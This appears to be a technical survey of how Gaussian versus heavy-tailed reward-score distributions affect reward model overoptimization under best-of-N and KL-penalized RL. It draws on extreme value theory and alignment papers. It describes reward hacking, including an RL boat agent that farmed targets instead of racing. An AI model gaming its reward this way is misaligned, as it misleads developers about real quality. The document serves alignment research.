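# Gaussian assumptions about reward scores, and what heavy tails imply for overoptimization

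## Proxy scores, optimization pressure and tails

Developers train and steer AI systems with numerical scores that only approximate what people want. Strong optimization against such a score selects the rare outputs that score highest, so its results depend on the upper tail of the score distribution, where the extreme values lie. Many methods and guarantees assume that this tail thins out as fast as that of a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A heavy tail thins out much more slowly, so extreme scores are far more common, and some of the guarantees fail.

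### Scores and what they approximate

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses, a few common and most extremely rare. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, a model used this way is called a policy. The base policy is the model before any optimization against the score.

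A reward model gives each response a numerical score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built one by showing people four responses to the same input and asking which was best. They trained a network to give the chosen response the highest score, then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's responses. This rescaling does not determine the shape of the distribution's tail.

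Call the output of the reward model the proxy score, U, and the quality that people actually want the true utility, V. The difference between them is the error, X, so that

U = V + X.

This split by itself assumes nothing, since X is just whatever is left over. Describing how X behaves does require assumptions, and the most consequential is that X is independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same split for any measure that stands in for a goal, such as citation counts for being a good scientist. If X and V are independent, the correlation between U and V is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the utility. If the error has a tenth of the utility's variance, the correlation is 0.95, and the proxy looks excellent. But the correlation summarizes the whole distribution, and an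 optimizer samples only part of it.

### Overoptimization

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Here U is the game score, V is success in the race, and nearly everything the agent scored in the lagoon was X.

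Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score past the point where true utility stops rising or starts to fall. It is also called reward hacking or Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The boat example shows only the end state. Tracing the whole curve requires knowing V, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its output, the gold reward, as the truth. They used the gold reward to label training data for smaller proxy models, optimized against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with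 a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and counts both plateaus and declines as overoptimization.

### Three models of optimization

The simplest way to model optimization is to keep only outputs with U of at least t and see how their average V changes as t rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suggest that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. Few real systems work quite like that, but the mathematics is simple.

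Developers use best-of-N in practice. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If u is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below the winner, then u has probability density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. With N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N therefore uses only the ranking of the scores. Replacing every score with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of the score, leaves the winner unchanged. A heavy tail in U can thus greatly inflate the winning score without changing which response wins, and the response determines V.

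In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training changes the model's own probabilities. The aim is a policy π that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy score under π, π₀ is the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The three models can disagree about the same score distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe failures that KL-penalized training permits under a broad class of heavy tails, so a result proved for one model needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

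### KL divergence and what the penalty is for

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy instead started at 0.9 and 0.1 and moved to 0.5 each, the divergence would be about 0.51 nats, so the order of the two distributions matters. If the new policy ever produces an answer that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

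Making a rare output more likely adds little KL divergence, because the log probability ratios are averaged using the new probabilities, and the output's new probability can still be small. For example, raising one answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.014 nats. This is harmless if the answer's score is ordinary, but if the score is extremely high, the same change can raise E[U] substantially. The KL theorems for heavy-tailed error build on this.

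Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near the base policy, because the reward model had learned from responses close to the base policy's and its scores become unreliable far from them. They also used it to keep the policy's outputs varied and, in tasks where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. In practice, the software subtracts β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of each response y. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation for language models, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end.

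The other two models of optimization also have a KL divergence. Keeping the top 1 percent of outputs moves the distribution by ln(100), or 4.6 nats. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula ln N − (N−1)/N, which gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000, the largest N they tried. KL is a good gauge of how hard the optimizer has pushed within one method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, RL used far more KL than best-of-N, both in reaching good gold scores and in overoptimizing. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL.

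### Light and heavy tails

The survival function of a score U is the probability P(U > x) that a random output scores above x. It falls from 1 towards 0 as x rises, and the tail is its behaviour at large x. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, this probability is 0.023 at x = 2 and 0.00003 at x = 4.

*An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) gives the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the average E[exp(λU)] is infinite for every λ > 0, and light-tailed if it is finite for at least one such λ. The factor exp(λU) gives enormous weight to high scores, so the average is finite only when high scores become rare quickly enough to compensate. Foss and colleagues also prove an equivalent version that is easier to picture, in which a tail is heavy exactly when no decaying exponential, C·exp(−λx), stays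 above the survival function, P(U > x). Kwa and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, that exp(λx)·P(U > x) tends to infinity for every λ > 0. The two definitions agree on all the distributions below.

| Distribution | Survival function at large x | P(U > 10) | Chance of passing 20 after passing 10 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | roughly exp(−x²/2) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | light |
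| Exponential, mean 1 | exp(−x) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | light |
| Log-normal (its logarithm is a standard Gaussian) | roughly exp(−(ln x)²/2) | 0.011 | 0.13 | heavy |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | proportional to x⁻³ | 0.0011 | 0.13 | heavy |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | (1 + x)⁻³ | 0.00075 | 0.14 | heavy |

The fourth column shows the difference best. A Gaussian score that has reached 10 will essentially never reach 20, whereas each of the heavy-tailed scores does so more than one time in ten. The exponential is the boundary between light and heavy tails because its chance of gaining another 10 points is the same whatever the current score.

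Some writers reserve the term "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, but the definition here is broader. It includes the log-normal distribution, even though its variance and all its higher moments are finite. A Weibull distribution, with survival function exp(−x^θ), is heavy-tailed for θ below 1, exponential at θ = 1, and about as thin-tailed as a Gaussian at θ = 2. Foss and colleagues show that the product of three independent Gaussian variables is heavy-tailed, even though each factor is light-tailed.

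### Why a bounded score can still behave as heavy-tailed

Strictly speaking, no reward model for text has a heavy-tailed score. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum. The survival function is zero above that maximum, which makes the tail light by definition.

The existence of a maximum score offers limited reassurance when there are too many possible inputs to find it by sampling. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a score effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the values it can take.

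Cutting off the table's Pareto distribution at a score of one million makes it formally light-tailed. But only one output in 60,000 scores above 38, and scores near the cutoff have a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸. Best-of-N will therefore give the same results with or without the cutoff at any practical N.

How much of the tail matters depends on the optimization method. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scores relate rank to utility in the same way except in the top fraction δ of outputs, their average utility under best-of-N can differ by at most N·δ times the full range of utility. At N = 100, a defect confined to the top millionth of outputs can therefore change average utility by at most 0.01% of that range. RL has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced, so training can move step by step to outputs that the base policy would practically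 never generate. The same score may therefore be effectively light-tailed for best-of-N but heavy-tailed for a long RL run.

### Quality or error

An output with a proxy score U of 10 might have a true utility V of 9 and an error X of 1, or the reverse, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The tail of U limits how far an optimizer can raise the score, but the effect on true utility depends on whether outputs in the far tail score highly because of V or because of X.

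Foss and colleagues illustrate how much tail shape matters with two independent variables that have the same Weibull distribution, considering only cases where their sum equals some large number. When the shape parameter θ is 2, each variable contributes about half of the sum. When θ = 1, every division between the two is equally likely. When θ = 0.5, one variable supplies almost all of the sum, which is known as the principle of a single big jump. Now suppose the two variables are the true utility V and the error X, which add up to the proxy score. With thin tails, part of an extreme score reflects real quality. With heavy tails, an extreme score means that either the output is exceptionally good or the error is exceptionally large, and the two are equally likely here because V and X have the same distribution. If their tails differ, the odds can be very uneven.

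Overoptimization can occur even when scores have thin tails. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers when both are Gaussian. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers' scores vary more, best-of-N improves accuracy at first. At larger N, incorrect answers dominate the top of the ranking, and accuracy falls.

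## How the highest of many scores grows

Best-of-N returns the highest of N scores, so the score it reaches depends on how fast the maximum grows with N. If one draw has probability F(x) of scoring at most x, then N independent draws all score at most x with probability F(x)^N. This formula is exact, but using it requires knowing F far out in the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives approximations for large N that require only the general shape of the tail.

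### The limit theorem and the tail index

Under the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws approaches a Gaussian shape, whatever distribution the draws come from, provided its variance is finite. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Let M be the highest of N draws, and suppose that for some constants a > 0 and b, which may depend on N, the distribution of (M − b)/a approaches a fixed shape as N grows. Then, apart from shifting and rescaling, and leaving aside the trivial case of a single point, the shape belongs to one of three families:

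- Gumbel, with P(M ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)), which covers the Gaussian and the exponential.
- Fréchet, with P(M ≤ x) = exp(−x^(−1/ξ)) for x > 0 and some ξ > 0, which covers power-law tails.
- Weibull, with P(M ≤ x) = exp(−(−x)^(−1/ξ)) for x < 0 and some ξ < 0, which covers scores that approach a fixed ceiling as a power.

*Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) combines the three formulas into one, exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), where ξ is the tail index. The combined formula approaches the Gumbel formula as ξ goes to zero.

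There are only three families because the limit must keep its shape when the number of draws doubles. The highest of 2N draws is the larger of two maxima, each taken over N draws, so the larger of two independent draws from the limit must have a distribution of the same shape. Taking the larger of two draws shifts the Gumbel distribution to the right by ln 2, stretches the Fréchet by a factor of 2^ξ, and squeezes the Weibull towards its ceiling.

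The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. For example, whole-number scores with geometric probabilities have none. The name Weibull can also mislead, because the Weibull distribution with survival function exp(−x^θ) has no upper bound and its maxima approach the Gumbel shape, not the Weibull shape.

### Growth rates

Among N draws, the expected number that score above x is N·P(U > x). The maximum usually lies near the level where this number equals 1, so a good first estimate comes from solving P(U > x) = 1/N:

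- For a standard Gaussian, exp(−x²/2) ≈ 1/N gives x ≈ √(2 ln N).
- For an exponential, exp(−x) = 1/N gives x = ln N.
- For a Weibull distribution, exp(−x^θ) = 1/N gives x = (ln N)^(1/θ).
- For a power law, x^(−1/ξ) = 1/N gives x = N^ξ.

The expected maximum grows at the same rates unless ξ is 1 or more. In that case, even a single draw has an infinite mean, so the expected maximum is infinite for every N.

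When scores are exponential, the average highest score has an exact formula. If N light bulbs have independent exponential lifetimes with mean 1, the first failure comes after 1/N on average, the next after a further 1/(N−1), and so on, until the last bulb takes another 1. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.58.

For the Gaussian, √(2 ln N) is also a strict upper bound on E[M], and the proof relies on the thin tail. For any λ > 0, exp(λM) is at most the sum of exp(λU) over the N draws, so its average is at most N·exp(λ²/2). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N), which gives the bound. The draws need not be independent, but E[exp(λU)] must be finite, and for a heavy tail it is infinite for every λ > 0. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic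 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* handles sub-Weibull scores with θ below 1 by averaging exp(|U|^θ), suitably scaled, instead. The resulting bound grows as (ln N)^(1/θ), and the paper shows that the exponent cannot be made smaller.

| Distribution of scores | Tail | ξ | Growth of expected maximum | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Gain from doubling N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
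| Uniform from 0 to 1 | light | −1 | 1 − 1/(N+1) | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |
| Standard Gaussian | light | 0 | √(2 ln N) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | light | 0 | ln N | 5.2 | 9.8 | 0.69 |
| Log-normal (its logarithm is a standard Gaussian) | heavy | 0 | exp(√(2 ln N)) | 14 | 50 | 9 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | heavy | 0 | (ln N)² | 29 | 97 | 14 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | heavy | 1/2 | √(πN) | 18 | 177 | 73 |

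The growth column gives only the leading behaviour, which can be inaccurate at practical N. For the Gaussian, √(2 ln N) is 3.03 at N = 100, but the true expected maximum is 2.51. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws at 5.015, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half that. The formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives a similar 2.50 at N = 100, and 3.86 at N = 10,000.

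After 10,000 draws, one more raises the expected maximum by about 0.000025 for the Gaussian, 0.0001 for the exponential and 0.009 for the Pareto. Each extra draw adds less than the one before in all three cases, even for the Pareto, whose maximum grows as N^ξ with ξ below 1. The cases differ more in how much the maximum rises when N doubles. For the Gaussian, doubling adds 0.24 at N = 100 but only 0.17 at N = 10,000. The exponential gains 0.69 every time, and the Pareto's maximum rises by 41 percent every time. A developer watching the proxy score would soon see little reason to keep sampling from the Gaussian, but might keep sampling from the Pareto for a long time, whether or not the extra score reflected any quality.

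The average maximum also predicts the result of a single run less well when the tail is heavy. The highest of 10,000 Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of only 0.30, so it is close to 3.9 in nearly every run. For the Pareto, the standard deviation is infinite. The highest score is below the average of 177 in nearly three runs out of four, because a few enormous maxima raise the average.

A thin tail can still yield high scores if the number of draws grows fast enough. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a theorem that links the maximum to the number of draws and the shape of the tail for any continuous distribution. Jones shows that ordinary thin-tailed distributions are enough to explain exponential growth from new ideas when the number of draws grows combinatorially, whereas economists had often assumed Pareto tails.

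### Heavy tails with ξ = 0

Every distribution with ξ above 0 is heavy-tailed, but many heavy-tailed distributions have ξ = 0. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, give the log-normal and the stretched exponential (a Weibull distribution with θ below 1) as examples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses the common shorthand that light tails lead to the Gumbel shape and heavy tails to the Fréchet. This is correct for the paper's examples, the Gaussian and the Pareto, but not for the log-normal and the stretched exponential, whose maxima approach the Gumbel shape even though their tails are heavy.

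Results about KL penalties depend on whether the tail is heavy, but *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) notes that ξ = 0 does not distinguish between the different tail weights in the Gumbel class. *Location- and scale-free procedures for distinguishing between distribution tail models* (2023) describes an extensive literature on telling Gumbel tails from Fréchet tails, but almost no work on telling tails apart within the Gumbel class. An estimate of ξ near zero is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's scores are light-tailed.

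ξ also does not determine which score grows faster at practical N. The Weibull with θ = 1/2 and the Pareto in the table both have a mean of 2. At N = 100 the Weibull has the higher expected maximum, 29 against 18, although its ξ is zero and the Pareto's is 1/2. The Pareto overtakes it only at about N = 1,100. The log-normal is easy to mistake for a power law. Doubling the number of draws from 10,000 to 20,000 raises its expected maximum by about 18 percent, as it would for a power law with ξ = 0.24. The matching ξ falls as N grows, but it is still above 0.15 at N = 100 million.

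A ceiling on the score makes the formal index ξ even less informative. Cutting off a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 at a score of one million changes ξ from 1/3 to −1 but makes no difference to best-of-N at any practical N.

### Slow convergence for Gaussian scores

The Gumbel limit is a poor approximation for the highest of N Gaussian scores unless N is extremely large. With the usual constants, the limit gives a probability of 0.368 that the highest of 100 draws falls below 2.37, while the exact probability is 0.406. For 100 million draws, at the level where the limit again gives 0.368, the exact probability is 0.387, so a million times as many draws only halves the error.

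In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount Hall's 1979 result that no choice of the constants a and b makes the largest error shrink faster than 1/ln N. For the usual constants, they derive the exact rate, (ln ln N)²/(16e·ln N), which is slower still. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that other members of the extreme value family, whose index ξ changes with N, fit Gaussian maxima better than the limit does. These members have ξ slightly below zero, so even perfectly Gaussian scores can appear to have a ceiling. When F is known, using F(x)^N directly avoids the problem.

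### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

The growth rates use N as the measure of optimization pressure, but training has no N. KL divergence provides a common scale. Suppose that no two responses have the same score and that each is individually very unlikely. A response's rank u, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below it, has density 1 under the base policy and N·u^(N−1) under best-of-N, so the logarithm of the density ratio is ln N + (N−1)·ln u. Under best-of-N, the average of ln u is −1/N, which gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

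KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original output distribution does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, because the calculation uses only ranks. For large N, it is about one nat less than ln N, the divergence from keeping only the top 1/N of outputs. It is 3.6 nats at N = 100 and 8.2 nats at N = 10,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though earlier papers used it as an equality. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better output, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the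 divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. This error is negligible for most long responses, but on a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" the paper found the formula loose even at N of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to scores with ties, by relating the ranks to the maxima of exponential variables.

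Pressure grows only with the logarithm of N, so applying strong pressure by sampling takes a very large number of samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that RL typically reached around 10 nats, in tasks such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. But it can do very well at low pressure. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the RL-trained model while using only 3.2 nats by the formula.

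Best-of-N also has a stricter limit that KL divergence does not express. It cannot make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy, because at least one of the N draws must produce the response, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. *BOND* (2024) gives the exact probability as the base probability multiplied by a sum of N terms, each at most 1, which implies the same limit. If scores are never negative, the average winning score is therefore at most N times the base policy's average, however heavy the tail.

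A trained policy with the same KL divergence has no such limit. If an output has a base probability of one in a billion, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten million runs. A policy with the same divergence of 3.6 nats can produce it about 20 percent of the time if all of that divergence comes from raising this output's probability.

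## Where alignment methods assume Gaussian or light-tailed scores

Alignment methods make assumptions about the tails of three quantities: the noise in people's judgements, the scores that a reward model gives to the base policy's responses, and the errors in those scores. An assumption that holds for one need not hold for the others. For example, the scores need not be Gaussian even if the noise in people's judgements is.

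### Noise in human judgements

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that when a person compares two items, the perceived quality of each is its score plus Gaussian noise, and the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the noise is independent and has variance τ² for both items, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s_A − s_B)/(τ√2)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Most reward models are instead trained with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

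P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Replacing Thurstone's Gaussian noise with Gumbel noise gives exactly this formula.

Both models describe how often people's choices go against given scores. The scores themselves could follow a Gaussian, a Pareto or any other distribution over outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* keeps its assumption about the scores separate from its assumption about the choices. Its theory assumes Gaussian gold rewards, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to generate noisy labels from them.

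Comparisons also reveal little about the size of large score gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that is 7 points better loses about one comparison in 1,100, and one that is 14 points better loses about one in 1.2 million. These two gaps are hard to distinguish with a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, so the far tail of the scores depends mainly on how the network extrapolates.

The choice of formula can change a tail from light to heavy. Suppose people behave as Thurstone described, and a developer with unlimited data fits Bradley–Terry scores by comparing every response with one fixed reference. A large Thurstone gap of g, in units of τ√2, becomes a Bradley–Terry gap of about g²/2. This turns a Gaussian tail into an exponential one, which is still light, but turns an exponential tail into one like exp(−√(2x)), which is heavy. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same responses,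 but reinforcement learning (RL) may behave quite differently because it responds to the size of the scores.

### The gold-reward experiments

Much of the later theory tries to explain the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022. They used a gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty.

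Let d = √KL, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the base policy. The fitted curves were

- R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- R = d(a − b·ln d) for RL,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The RL curve returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold near the start of training.

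The best-of-N formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. They also found that:

- The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In RL, a hardly changed at all.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.
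- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

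Gao and colleagues used d = √KL because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. This scale also suits Gaussian scores, because shifting a Gaussian with standard deviation σ upwards by σd√2 gives a KL divergence of exactly d². Gaussian proxy scores would therefore rise linearly with d. Under best-of-N, exponential scores would rise roughly as d², and power-law scores as exp(ξd²). The measured proxy scores did eventually rise roughly linearly, although the best-of-N curve bent slightly downwards and no simple formula fitted well. The proxy scores therefore show no sign of a heavy tail up to a KL divergence of 10 nats, yet the gold reward still fell.

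### Their Gaussian model of error

To explain part of the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues used a model in which the true utility V and the error X are independent and Gaussian. Outputs with proxy score u then have an average utility of

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

Each extra point of proxy score brings 0.91 points of utility if the error has a tenth of the utility's variance, and half a point if the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result when V is Gaussian and the error is confined to a narrow range.

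In this model, utility always rises with the proxy score. Since the gold reward in their experiments fell, they concluded that either the errors broke these assumptions or some other mechanism caused the fall. They favoured the second explanation, that optimization moves the policy towards outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores become unreliable. They attributed the b term mostly to these unreliable scores, and the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to the ordinary selection of noise.

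Simulations in *Whether or Where?* show that the first explanation could also produce a fall. They combine a bounded, uniformly distributed utility with independent errors and apply best-of-N with N up to 512. Average utility never fell with Gaussian errors or with Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, though it mostly levelled off in the Laplace case. With errors from Student-t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at every simulated correlation between proxy and utility. The t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy-tailed, but utility rose throughout the tested range because its downturn comes at a larger N. A test at moderate N can therefore miss a heavy tail in the errors.

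Nor does a fall in utility prove that the errors are heavy-tailed, since Gaussian scores can produce one too.

### Later tests and derivations of the curves

The 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested the RL curve on methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

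The rise and fall in true reward can also be derived without assuming a Gaussian. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. The proof's only assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded, so a single peak is weak evidence about how heavy the tails are.

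*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives the initial √KL rise by assuming that true utility is Gaussian and independent across responses. Suppose the preference data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. If utility has standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2·min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The limit rises with √KL until the preference data become the constraint, then stays flat. Because it is only an upper limit, it is consistent with a later decline but does not imply one.

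The paper tested how the highest gold reward depends on M, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a fit in √(ln M), the Gaussian form, explained 99.2 percent of the variation, and a fit in √M explained 80.3 percent. But a fit in ln M, the form for exponential utilities, explained 99.0 percent, so the data for this proxy hardly distinguish a Gaussian tail from an exponential one. The Gaussian form fit significantly better for proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the labels had no noise. With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels, the fits were slightly looser but the trend was similar.

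### Guarantees for best-of-N and KL-limited policies

Mroueh shows that a √KL limit on the proxy score follows from the tail of the base policy's scores, whatever the optimization method. The scores are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ² if ln E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Other conditions give other limits:

| Condition on the base policy's scores | Largest possible gain in average score | At 10 nats, with B, σ and c all equal to 1 |
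|---|---|---|
| Between −B and B | B√(2·KL) | 4.5 |
| Sub-Gaussian | σ√(2·KL) | 4.5 |
| Sub-gamma (between Gaussian and exponential), with scale c | σ√(2·KL) + c·KL | 14.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | no limit | no limit |

The last row comes from Kwa and colleagues, who prove that with a heavy-tailed base distribution, a policy can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For best-of-N, the KL term in the other rows is at most ln N − (N−1)/N. Mroueh considers the first condition, that scores are bounded, unrealistic because reward models usually end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded. Even if a maximum B exists, the limit is of little use when B is hundreds of standard deviations above a typical score.

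These limits apply to the proxy score, not to true utility. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can beat the √KL limit, and suggests raising it with a base policy whose rewards have a heavier tail. This helps if the extra score reflects quality, but it also allows larger errors in the proxy score. To bound the gain in true utility under best-of-N, Mroueh assumes that the error does not exceed some ε for any output, which is a much stronger assumption than a light tail.

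Besides their limit on KL divergence, Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-N response beats a fresh response from the base policy with probability at most N/(N+1), or about 99 percent at N = 100. Both results depend only on how the scores rank, so they hold even when the scores are heavy-tailed. But the proxy decides which response wins, so a high win rate does not imply high utility.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that best-of-N approaches the best policy that RL could find within a KL limit. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that the score is a sum of bounded per-token rewards. When N is the exponential of the KL limit, the average rewards of the two methods converge as responses get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model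 Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. For these models, the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions, divided by response length, tends to zero.

This equivalence requires a light tail. The best KL-limited policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a heavy-tailed score, E[exp(U/β)] is infinite, so no such policy exists, though best-of-N still works. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find that, for a single-step output with continuous scores, the two methods match exactly only when the score has a ceiling and its distance below that ceiling follows an exponential distribution. The match is therefore not exact even for Gaussian scores.

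Other recent methods assume a tail shape directly. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) treats scores above a high threshold as Gaussian and extrapolates from a sample to predict the results of further sampling. In the paper's measurements, the upper tails of the scores closely matched a truncated Gaussian, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed. The extrapolation could still fail for scores rarer than those in the sample. For example, a Gaussian matched to the 90th and 99th percentiles of a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom puts the one-in-10,000 score at 8.4, but the true value is 22.

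*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) assumes that the reward model's errors are Gaussian. It concludes that the average error of the selected response grows without limit under best-of-N but approaches a finite value under the paper's privacy-preserving variant. That value is proportional to the errors' variance, which is infinite for power-law errors with ξ above 1/2.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. Under the standard definition, any score bounded this way is light-tailed.

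### Uncertainty estimates and ensembles

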